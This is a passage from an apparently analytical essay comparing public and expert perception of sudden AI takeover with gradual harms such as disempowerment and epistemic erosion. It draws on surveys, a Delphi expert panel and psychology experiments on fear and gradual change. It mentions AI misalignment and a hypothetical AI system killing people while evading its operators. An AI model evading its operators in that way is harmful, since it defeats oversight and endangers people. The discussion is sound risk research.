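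People may worry most about slow or familiar harms, even if they consider other harms more severe. Brauner and colleagues cite an American survey by Elsey and Moss (2023) as evidence that existential risk is not a major concern for most people, who worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. That would be consistent with the German answers on likelihood. A person can think extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still spend more time worrying about losing her job, because job loss seems likely and would affect her personally.

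Control matters a lot to the German public, however. When Brauner and colleagues asked participants to choose the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, followed by 13% who chose transparency. Lack of control is part of dread, so this preference could reflect fear of a takeover, but it could just as well reflect unease about the gradual version, in which people hand over one decision after another.

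### A panel of 272 experts

The most detailed expert ratings, which cover severity and likelihood separately, come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risks in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their ratings. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025.

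The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The levels had definitions for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
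| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

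This scale suits gradual catastrophes better than the 1978 questions do, because an outcome can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies. A global breakdown of truth and trust also counts, so the scale covers epistemic erosion.

Suppose an expert assigns 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. Her probability of catastrophe is 20%, and her mean severity is 3.5 (0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5), very close to the panel's average for the risks it rated highest.

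If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The five with the highest mean severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
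| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The 18 risks in the headline result can count as catastrophic without killing a million people. A financial loss of $100 billion is enough, and steady losses can add up to that. One expert argued that AI-assisted scams already pass the threshold because they cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes used to define a single level of severity may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

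### Slow and abrupt risks in the expert ratings

The panel did not consistently rank abrupt risks first. It rated weapons and dangerous capabilities as the most likely of the five risks to cause catastrophic harm. But power centralisation and false information, which usually build up over time, had almost the same mean severity, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlapped. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI misalignment, the risk closest to a takeover, at about 17%, slightly below its estimate for power centralisation.

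Saeri and colleagues also had the experts repeat the exercise on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The chance of catastrophic harm fell most for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics and misalignment, by 8 to 10 percentage points each. Five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
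- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralisation (11%)

Misalignment fell to 9%. Three of the five that remained are slow social or environmental processes. The usual reason for fearing sudden catastrophes more is that slow ones leave time to act. The experts took that time into account, at least over five years, and still expected a substantial chance of catastrophe from inequality under ordinary policy. Several of them wrote that such problems are entrenched or reinforce themselves. However, risks that start with a higher probability also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate this effect from the experts' views on which risks are easier to reduce.

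The scale distorts comparisons between slow and abrupt risks in two opposite ways. The five-year limit understates slow risks. If gradual disempowerment takes thirty years, most of its harm falls after 2030 and shouldn't count. The cap on severity understates abrupt risks, since a takeover that kills everyone gets a 5, the same as a disaster that kills slightly more than a million people. The published ratings don't show which distortion is larger. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster crossing one of the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so.

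Different experts also rated different risks, because each rated severity only in areas they knew. Thirty-four people claimed the expertise to assess environmental harm, and 125 claimed it for misalignment. A high rating for a slow risk may therefore partly reflect how worried the specialists in that field are.

One question avoids this problem because all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most.

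| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The list of concerns also mixes slow and abrupt risks. "Loss of consensus reality", the panel's nearest equivalent to epistemic erosion, ranked level with dangerous capabilities, although it was not among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on the list but only 20th in severity. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and would be very hard to reverse once it was part of how institutions work.

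If dread distorted these experts' concerns, sudden and violent risks should rank higher as concerns than as severe harms. But overreliance, a gradual risk, ranked higher as a concern than as a severe harm. The experts may have been thinking of harm after 2030 or of losses that the scale doesn't capture. The difference might also arise because only specialists rated severity, while everyone reported their concerns.

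### Can expert judgment show that the public is wrong?

Researchers who call public fears distorted usually compare them with expert assessments. In the early psychometric studies, experts' ratings of risk closely followed annual deaths, so anyone could check them against the death counts. An expert's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover may be better informed than a layperson's, but nobody can yet check it this way because there is no record of similar events.

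Whether the public seems too worried about AI can also depend on which experts it is compared with. The mostly German academics were confident that AI won't destroy humanity within a decade, and by their standard the public is too pessimistic. The 272 members of the Delphi panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with extra precautions, which suggests the public might be too relaxed. The two groups answered very different questions and don't strictly contradict each other, but a writer could easily pick whichever one supports the conclusion they already favour.

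Both groups have weaknesses as a standard. Just over half of the 119 academics described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert. The Delphi panel consists of specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and people who find AI alarming are presumably more likely to specialize in its risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case with a threshold of 800 million deaths, so their lower figures don't show that the panel exaggerated.

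Expertise in machine learning or security can improve an estimate of how likely an outcome is, but it gives nobody special authority on how bad that outcome would be. Even a perfectly calibrated expert could not settle whether a comfortable life without political influence is a worse fate for humanity than the death of a million people. When the academics and the public disagree about the value of a world with fewer jobs, the academics' view has no more authority than the public's.

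A researcher could look for distortion without deciding who is right by asking the same people how likely and how bad a sudden and a gradual catastrophe would be, and how much each worries them. Anyone who rates the two as equally likely and equally bad but worries more about the sudden one must have some other reason, which might be a good one, such as wanting time to say goodbye to their family.

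The German survey came fairly close to this. It had separate questions about how likely each outcome was and how good or bad it would be, but it had no question about worry and no description of how fast things would happen.

### The profiles that the paradigm predicts

None of these surveys had people rate a sudden and a gradual AI catastrophe on the classic scales. The profiles in the next table are therefore inferred from how people rate other hazards.

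| Scenario | Kills many at once | Fatal | Delayed | Hard to observe or unfamiliar | Predicted dread | Predicted unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover | Very high | Very high | Low to medium | Medium to high | Very high | Medium to high |
| Gradual disempowerment | Low | Low, or no clear answer | High | High | Low to medium | Very high |
| Diffuse economic harm | Low | Low | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium | Medium |
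| Epistemic erosion | Low | Low, or no clear answer | High | High | Low | High |

The three slow scenarios have different profiles. People know what unemployment is, and many have experienced it or watched a relative go through it, so diffuse economic harm should seem much less unknown than a slow loss of human influence or of shared knowledge. Gradual disempowerment might score higher on dread than epistemic erosion because it involves a loss of control by definition.

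Dread generally raises the perceived risk of other hazards. If it does the same for AI, people should consider an abrupt takeover by far the riskiest of the four. The German ratings give little support for this. The statements closest to a takeover had personal risk ratings of 42 and 57, compared with 49 for the loss of many jobs and 56 for AI control over the messages people receive. But participants were probably not picturing a takeover in any detail, since they rated human extinction about as negatively as loneliness.

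## Experiments on deaths that come at once or over time

An experiment, unlike a survey of many hazards, can describe the same hazard to everyone and change only the death toll. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine such experiments, which tested whether fear keeps growing with the number of deaths.

### Fear of 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths

In the first experiment, 83 students at the University of Granada read about an unknown, deadly disease affecting their town. Each student read one randomly assigned forecast, which said the disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people there within a week. The students then rated how afraid they would be, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much").

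Students who read about 100 deaths were on average 1.4 points more afraid than those who read about 10. Those who read about 1,000 were no more afraid than those who read about 100 (a difference of −0.04). Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found the same pattern with 44 people recruited online, and with two other hazards: poisonous fumes from a factory (30 Americans) and an earthquake (another 30).

These samples are small. In the factory experiment, the difference between 10 and 100 deaths was 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.11. That is not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper reports a significant increase in all four experiments. Small samples are an even bigger problem for a finding of no difference, because they can easily miss a real difference.

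Galesic and Garcia-Retamero repeated the disease experiment three more times, with students in Granada, members of a German online panel and students in Berlin. They state exact differences for five of the seven experiments of this type. In an average of those five that gives more weight to the more precise ones, fear rises by about 1.3 points from 10 to 100 deaths and changes by about −0.2 points from 100 to 1,000, each with a margin of error of roughly half a point. Fear might therefore rise slightly between 100 and 1,000 deaths, but by much less than between 10 and 100.

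Two more mundane explanations don't fit the results. Participants had room on the scale to rate 1,000 deaths higher than 100, since the average rating for 100 deaths was never above 8. They also distinguished between the two numbers. When participants rated how large a number seemed on its own, 1,000 scored 1.6 to 2 points higher than 100, and members of the German panel expected to be clearly more upset by losing 1,000 euros than by losing 100.

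Two of the nine experiments reversed the question. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero asked 92 Americans, and later another 86, how many people would have to die for them to feel each of five levels of fear, from "not at all afraid" to "very afraid". The median answers were these:

| Level of fear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Second group | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |

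The answers varied widely, but most people reached the highest level of fear at 500 deaths or fewer, far below the death tolls in stories about AI takeovers. This alone doesn't prove that fear stops rising, because the task required everyone to attach some number to the top of the scale, and some people may have chosen 100 because it is a round number.

### Why fear might level off

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero predicted the plateau from the size of people's social circles. People rarely keep in active contact with more than 100 to 200 others. For most of human history, someone who lost that whole group might have spent days or longer alone, with nobody to help them hunt, fend off predators or treat injuries. People who especially feared dangers of that size may have been more likely to protect their group and survive. A danger that kills 1,000 can't do much more damage to a circle of 100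 than a danger that kills 100, so it should cause no more fear.

The evidence for this account is mixed. The second group of Americans also listed the people they were in regular contact with, and the median was 77, not far from 100. Participants with smaller circles reached maximum fear at lower death tolls (a median of 40, against 150 for the others). But the correlation between circle size and the most frightening death toll was only 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people may rely on a general sense of the typical circle's size. That could be true, but it makes the account hard to distinguish from any other theory in which fear levels off near 100.

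The social-circle account also has a problem with arithmetic. Suppose a disease kills people at random in a town of 100,000, where a woman has 77 friends and relatives. If 100 people die, she has a 0.1% chance of dying and about a 7% chance of losing at least one of them. If 1,000 die, those chances rise to 1% and 54%. Someone judging the danger to herself and her circle should therefore fear the larger outbreak far more. The participants did not, and the size of their towns made no reliable difference. The account works only if people react to the number itself, as though 100 deaths meant the loss of everyone they know.

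One rival explanation is that people struggle to imagine groups larger than those they deal with personally. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero doubt this because modern life is full of crowds. Another is psychophysical numbing, the idea that each additional death adds less to people's reaction than the one before. Its standard form predicts that equal ratios produce equal increases in fear, so going from 100 to 1,000 deaths should add as much fear as going from 10 to 100. The experiments rule out this prediction, at least for fear of a danger close to home.

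The final experiment was also meant to distinguish the plateau from numbing. Ninety students in Berlin rated their fear of a disease among people in Germany, people in Egypt and German tourists in Egypt. For people in Germany, fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths and then levelled off. For the other two groups, the number of deaths made no significant difference. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero conclude that the pattern concerns threats to one's own community rather than sympathy for strangers. This fits the idea of a threatened group, but 100 deaths in a country of about 80 million would be unlikely to include anyone in most students' social circles.

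### One large accident or many small ones

The fear experiments compare larger and smaller death tolls. Other studies keep the expected number of deaths the same and test whether people would rather have them all at once or spread over many accidents. People who prefer many small accidents to one large one are called catastrophe averse, and those with the opposite preference are called catastrophe accepting.

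Economists often express these attitudes by giving an accident with *N* deaths a social cost of *N*^α. For example, 10 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths both amount to 10 expected deaths. If α is 1, their expected social costs are equal. If α is 1.2, the expected social cost is about 16 for the certain deaths and 25 for the gamble, so a planner should avoid the gamble. If α is 0.84, it is about 6.9 for the certain deaths and 4.8 for the gamble, so the planner should take the gamble.

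α was long commonly thought to be greater than 1 for most people. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed the studies and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results in their summary table, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. (ICSI, a French institute for industrial safety, published the review as *Catastrophe aversion* in 2016, and a journal version appeared in *Environmental and Resource Economics* in 2017.)

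Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought separate accidents were worse. When they had to divide a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents. Respondents wanted more spent on saving a life on the Underground than on the roads because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and the possibility of a large accident did not add to this preference.

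That result fits poorly with the psychometric account of dread, which groups lack of control and the power to kill many people at once in one dimension. The two may be correlated in ratings of hazards even if only one affects how much people think society should spend.

*Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell, 2012) reports a survey in which Swedes chose between preventing one large accident and preventing many small ones, with the same number of lives saved. The public's most common answer was to prevent the small accidents, though many people considered the projects equally good. Administrators in fire and rescue services split almost evenly. Many other studies required people to choose one option, so some of the apparent willingness in those studies to accept a large accident over many small ones may come from people with no strong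 preference.

### What the choices reveal

People may make a choice that counts as catastrophe accepting for reasons that have little to do with catastrophes. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. They could give everyone a low dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give the 50 northerners a double dose and the 50 southerners none, leaving northerners with a 5% chance and southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths was 10 either way.

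All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths slightly more variable. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with the other option, a difference almost nobody would notice. It would be obvious to anyone, however, that the other option gave half the island no medicine. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

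Fairness can matter to people even when the options differ greatly in how much the number of deaths could vary. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether it would be better to sacrifice one anonymous person so that 99 others survive, or to let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. Both options have one expected death, but the second carries a 26% chance that at least two people die. One hundred participants chose the sacrifice, the catastrophe-averse option. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

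Wording can reverse preferences too. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, exactly 400 would die. The other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when they were described in terms of lives saved. When Druckman later described the options in terms of both deaths and survivors, 43% chose the certain result. It would be hard to infer a stable attitude to catastrophe from any one of these figures.

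In one of Rheinberger's earlier studies, participants said that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. Someone who holds this view would have a reason to prevent the small accidents first, even if they find a large one more horrifying.

The type of hazard also seems to matter. Rheinberger's study of road accidents produced the α of 0.84 used above. In a Japanese study of electricity generation, Itaoka and colleagues instead found catastrophe aversion. People focused on how many a nuclear accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich connect this difference to dread, since nuclear accidents are rare and beyond an individual's control. An AI takeover has more in common with a nuclear accident than with a car crash, so most of the 19 results may be a poor guide to it.

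There is also a dispute about the statistics. British rail operators used to spend three times as much to prevent a death in a major accident as in a smaller one, and in 2003 the rail safety board told them they could stop. The engineer Philip Thomas argues that this advice relied on an index that gave too little weight to people who wanted more spent on large accidents (*Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents*, 2014). He recommends the ordinary average, but that is also biased when applied to ratios. If one person wants three times as much spent per death in large accidents and another wants a third as much, their average is 1.67, although their preferences are equally strong in opposite directions. Thomas's criticism casts doubt on the British survey results that used the index, but it doesn't affect studies that counted how many people chose each option.

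Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that an accident's societal impact should not be calculated from its death toll, because accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. On this view, an incident in which an AI system killed three people while evading its operators could reasonably alarm the public more than a bus crash that killed thirty, and no value of α would explain why.

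### Fear ratings against choices

People fear an accident with 100 deaths more than one with 10 but often prefer to prevent many small accidents. These findings are compatible, because someone choosing between preventing one accident with 100 deaths and ten accidents with 10 deaths each should prioritise the large one only if it is more than ten times as bad as each small one, not just somewhat more frightening. The fear experiments show no sign of a tenfold difference, although a rating scale from 0 to 10 could hardly register one.

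Fear ratings and choices also measure different things. In the fear experiments, people imagined a danger to their own town and rated their fear. In the choice studies, they usually acted as planners deciding about strangers, and had reason to consider fairness, blame and the number of accidents. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) found that features known to affect risk perception also affected which safety programmes people favoured. But when people traded deaths from one hazard against deaths from another, these features had a much smaller effect than the differences built into public policy at the time.

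Another difference is that participants in most of the fear experiments saw a single death toll, while those in the choice studies compared options side by side. People who see only one number can badly misjudge its size. In an experiment by Birnbaum that Galesic and Garcia-Retamero cite, one group rated 9 as larger than another group rated 221, probably because 9 is large for a single-digit number and 221 is small for a three-digit one. Similarly, someone reading about 10 deaths from a disease may compare them with a bad outbreak of food poisoning, and someone reading about 1,000 may think of a pandemic.

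Galesic and Garcia-Retamero reply that their participants gave higher ratings to larger numbers when the numbers were presented on their own, even though each person saw only one. So judging numbers separately does not always hide the difference between 100 and 1,000, but it may still do so when the numbers refer to deaths. None of the nine experiments tested this by having the same people rate their fear of both tolls. In Berlin, each student rated three communities but only one death toll. People who saw both tolls would probably call 1,000 deaths more frightening, if only to be consistent.

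Whether separate ratings or direct comparisons are more informative depends on what a researcher wants to predict. People usually come across one frightening AI story at a time, so separate ratings may predict their reactions well. Direct comparisons are more relevant to a government dividing a budget between takeover risks and slower harms, because it is considering both at once.

### When the deaths run into billions

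If fear stops rising at around 100 deaths, fear ratings cannot rank AI catastrophes whose death tolls differ by billions. A person might rate her fear at 8 for both an AI-assisted cyberattack that kills 1,000 people and a takeover that kills 8 billion. Her equal ratings would not show that she considers the two equally bad.

Nobody in these experiments rated fear of more than 1,000 deaths, so extending the plateau to billions is an extrapolation. Only one study in Rheinberger and Treich's table, by Sunstein, went beyond 100,000 deaths, and it concerned choices rather than fear. Extinction would also kill the respondent and everyone she loves, and judgements about it may depend on the loss of future generations. Fear might well start rising again above 1,000 deaths.

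The research does not isolate the effect of speed. Every disease, fume leak and earthquake in the fear experiments killed people within a week. The choice studies compare one accident with many but seldom give the period over which the many would occur.

Still, the fear experiments suggest one way that speed could matter. Suppose an AI catastrophe kills a billion of the world's 8 billion people. If it happens in a day, an average town of 100,000 loses 12,500 people. If the same deaths are spread evenly over 20 years, the town loses about 12 people a week. If residents react to each week's local deaths, the slow catastrophe resembles the forecast of 10 deaths and the fast one is far up on the plateau. Based on the experiments, fear would then differ by a little over one point on the scale, although the total number of deaths is the same.

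Asking people how afraid they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they think a sudden catastrophe is worse. A matching task might work better. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), participants filled in a missing number to make two medical projects equally attractive. For AI, a researcher could ask how many deaths spread over 20 years would be as bad as a million deaths in one day. Someone who answered a million would consider speed irrelevant to severity, and someone who answered three million would consider each sudden death three times as bad as a gradual one. Answers could run into the billions because the question, unlike a rating scale, sets no maximum, though people might still contradict their answers when forced to choose.

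## Experiments on how people judge gradual change

In the fear experiments, participants read a forecast that stated the final number of deaths. People living through a slow catastrophe would have no such forecast. They would see a series of small changes and have to work out whether anything was wrong and how bad it was. Psychologists have studied such judgments with lake ice, jars of pennies and other everyday materials. None of the experiments in this section involve AI.

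People may fail to react to a slow change because they don't notice it, or because they notice it and judge it to be mild. Only the second reason concerns perceived severity, since people can't judge how bad a loss is before they know about it. Better statistics might help people who haven't noticed a decline, but would do little for people who have seen the statistics and still consider the decline mild.

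### Lake ice and winter temperatures

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the same slow trend seems worse when it is shown with data that have only two possible values. The journal version, published in 2025, is titled *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The researchers recruited 799 Americans and analysed the answers of 766. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. About half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those winters.

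The researchers generated the graphs in 18 pairs. Within each pair, temperature and freezing had equally strong correlations with time, so neither graph showed a statistically stronger trend. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Saw temperatures | Saw lake record |
|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 |
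| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The difference on the first question is 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the lake record gave a higher rating than roughly two-thirds of those who saw the temperature graph. People who saw the lake record thought the temperature had changed more, even though they saw no temperatures.

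Liu and colleagues found the effect again with 440 new participants and with records from five real lakes (7.76 against 6.71, among 235 people). They chose the lakes whose freezing records had the strongest trends in a database, so the real-world result applies to clear trends rather than faint ones.

In one control experiment, the researchers tested whether people give the temperature graph lower ratings simply because they can't see the trend among the ups and downs. They recruited another 301 participants and drew a trendline through the graph for some of them. The lake record still got higher ratings for impact, so a failure to notice the warming can't explain the whole difference.

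The ratings are an imperfect measure of perceived severity, however, because the question "How much has climate change affected the town?" is about the size of an effect. A person could think the town has changed enormously without considering the loss of a skating season very bad.

### An illusion of sudden shifts

None of the Townsville graphs contained a sudden change. The researchers made the chance of freezing fall at a constant rate, but they suspected that people would see a jump in the lake record. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether the graph contained a "changepoint", meaning a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Those who saw the lake record also agreed more closely about the year of the changepoint. With both kinds of graph, people who reported a changepoint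 rated the impact of climate change higher.

Liu and colleagues then built a computer model to find out why a steady trend might look like a jump. For the lake record, it works like this:

1. Assume that the record contains one jump, and that every year is equally likely to be the year of the jump.
2. Split the record at one of the years. Assume that the lake froze with one fixed probability before the split and a different fixed probability after it.
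3. Calculate how probable the actual record would be if that were true.
4. Do the same for every other year, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example, the chance of freezing is 90% before the jump and 10% after it, and the lake freezes in the first, second, fourth and fifth of eight winters. A jump after the fifth winter leaves one exception, the third winter, and gives the record a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1. A jump after the second, fourth or sixth winter leaves two exceptions, and each additional exception makes the record nine times less probable. After rescaling, the model gives a jump after the fifth winter a probability of 73% and each of those three alternatives about 8%. Yet the same record could easily have come from a lake whose chance of freezing fell a little every year.

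For temperatures, the model assumes a different average before and after the jump, with the same random variation around both. A slow drift can look like ordinary variation, so no single year stands out as the year of the jump. When Liu and colleagues set the model to assume that winters vary much less than they really do, sharp peaks appeared for the temperature data too.

The model shows that people could see jumps in the lake record even if they reason carefully. But it doesn't include the possibility of a steady decline, so it can only treat a trend as a jump. Someone who considered both possibilities might not mistake a steady decline for a jump.

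The illusion may also explain only a small part of the difference in ratings. Going by the averages Liu and colleagues published for the second experiment, people who saw the lake record rated the impact about 0.77 points higher overall. They were 17 percentage points more likely to report a changepoint, and people who reported one gave ratings 0.7 to 1 point higher. Multiplying these last two figures gives 0.11 to 0.17 points, at most about a fifth of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because the yes-or-no question didn't measure how sharp the jump seemed. The causation could also run the other way, if people who saw a large change were more inclined to call it sudden.

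Liu and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including that a yes-or-no graph is easier to read and that people care about skating. To test the role of emotion, they showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data with different labels. Some saw "froze" and "did not freeze", and others saw labels saying whether the temperature was above or below 29°F. The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was clear.

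Another possibility is that the higher ratings are reasonable. In one pair of graphs, the correlation with time was 0.47. For the lake, that corresponds roughly to freezing in nine winters out of ten at the start and one in ten at the end. For the temperatures, it corresponds to a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations. The two trends are equally strong, but people can see what the warming did in the lake record and have to guess its effects from the temperature graph. The people who saw the lake record may have been wrong about how suddenly the change happened but right that it was large.

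### Misconduct that worsens in small steps

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied whether people responsible for catching a problem will let it through if it grows slowly, a question closer to gradual disempowerment. Their results looked strong, but Bazerman no longer stands by them.

In the first of their four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they saw an estimate of the amount and could either reject it or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate within 10%. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. From round 11 on, both groups saw the same estimates, all far too high. The gradual group approved 52% of these,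 compared with 24% in the abrupt group.

Participants had a financial reason to approve. Signing off on a $14 estimate earned them 4% of it, or 56 cents, and carried a 10% risk of a $5 fine, or 50 cents on average. Someone who approved could therefore have missed the inflation, or noticed it and taken the money. In the fourth study, Gino and Bazerman removed this ambiguity by paying 65 people $1 for each correct answer. Approval rates fell to 19% in the gradual group and 3% in the abrupt group, but the gap remained. In another study, participants estimated the jar's contents themselves after twelve rounds. The average estimate was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group.

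Even at face value, these results are mostly about whether people notice a change. People who are paid to be accurate and still approve $14 are wrong about how much money is in the jar, and they may not tolerate cheating at all. The abrupt group also had more chances to learn what $10 in pennies looks like, because they saw ten accurate estimates before the jump, while the gradual group saw only three within the permitted 10%.

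The larger problem is that the results may not be real. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

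Separately, *Clusterfake*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, described evidence of fraud in four articles that Gino co-wrote. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino has denied committing fraud. Bazerman, though, says he abandoned the 2009 paper because of the failed replication. One failed replication can't prove that the effect does not exist, but it makes the 52% and 24% figures very weak evidence.

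Other research, including *The Slippery Slope* (2015), examines how people's own misconduct grows. Big Think quotes figures from an experiment in which people could cheat for money over three rounds. When the reward rose in steps, 60% cheated in the final round for $2.50 per problem, compared with about 30% when people had no opportunity to cheat in the first two rounds. People who have already cheated have a reason to excuse cheating that outside observers lack, so this is weak evidence of how people judge changes that others bring about. It may be more relevant to managers who hand over their own decisions to AI one at a time.

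### Moving reference points and small steps

Two mechanisms could explain why people would tolerate a change in small steps that they would reject all at once. First, their reference point, the state of affairs they compare the present with, may move with experience. Gino and Bazerman describe a version of this in which people use past actions as benchmarks for new ones. Second, each step may be too small to notice. Both explanations are plausible whether or not the jar studies' findings hold. Liu and colleagues also regard people's tendency to get used to a worsening environment as a serious obstacle to action on climate change.

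The jar can still illustrate how the mechanisms work together. Suppose three people start with a reference point of $10 and object when an estimate exceeds their reference point by more than $1. Ann never changes her reference point, Ben moves his halfway towards each new estimate, and Carla moves hers the whole way. The table shows how far each estimate is above each person's reference point.

| | Estimate | Ann | Ben | Carla |
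|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $10.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Step 2 | $10.80 | $0.80 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Step 3 | $11.20 | $1.20 | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Step 10 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| One jump instead | $14.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

All three would object to the single jump. If the same $4 change is spread over ten steps, Ann objects at the third step, while Ben and Carla never do. Someone who remembers the starting point can still notice a change made in small steps.

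Ben's gap levels off at 80 cents because his reference point eventually rises as fast as the estimates. If each step has size *s* and a person closes a fraction *k* of the gap each time, the gap approaches *s*/*k*. For Ben, this is $0.40/0.5, or 80 cents. If he closed only a fifth of the gap each time, it would approach $2, and he would object at the fourth step. Whether people react therefore depends on how fast things change relative to how fast they adapt.

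The same arithmetic implies that alarm about a sudden change fades if the new situation persists. After a jump to $14, Ben's reference point moves to $12, then $13, then $13.50, so the fourth estimate of $14 is only 50 cents above it. Survivors of a catastrophe might eventually get used to the outcome, however quickly it arrived.

The threshold could reflect either what Ben notices or how he judges it. If $1 is the smallest difference he can see, he doesn't know that the estimates have risen. If he sees every increase but considers anything under $1 too trivial to mention, he has noticed the change and judged it mild. His approvals look the same in both cases, but a researcher could tell the cases apart by asking him what the estimates were at the beginning, and then how acceptable he finds the total increase.

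Judging a loss from a shifted reference point is not always a mistake. Someone who has adjusted to a smaller income may suffer less from it than she expected, so her milder judgment could be accurate about her happiness. A similarly mild judgment about losing political influence would be less accurate, because getting used to having no say doesn't restore the ability to change a bad policy.

### How much evidence people need to see a decline

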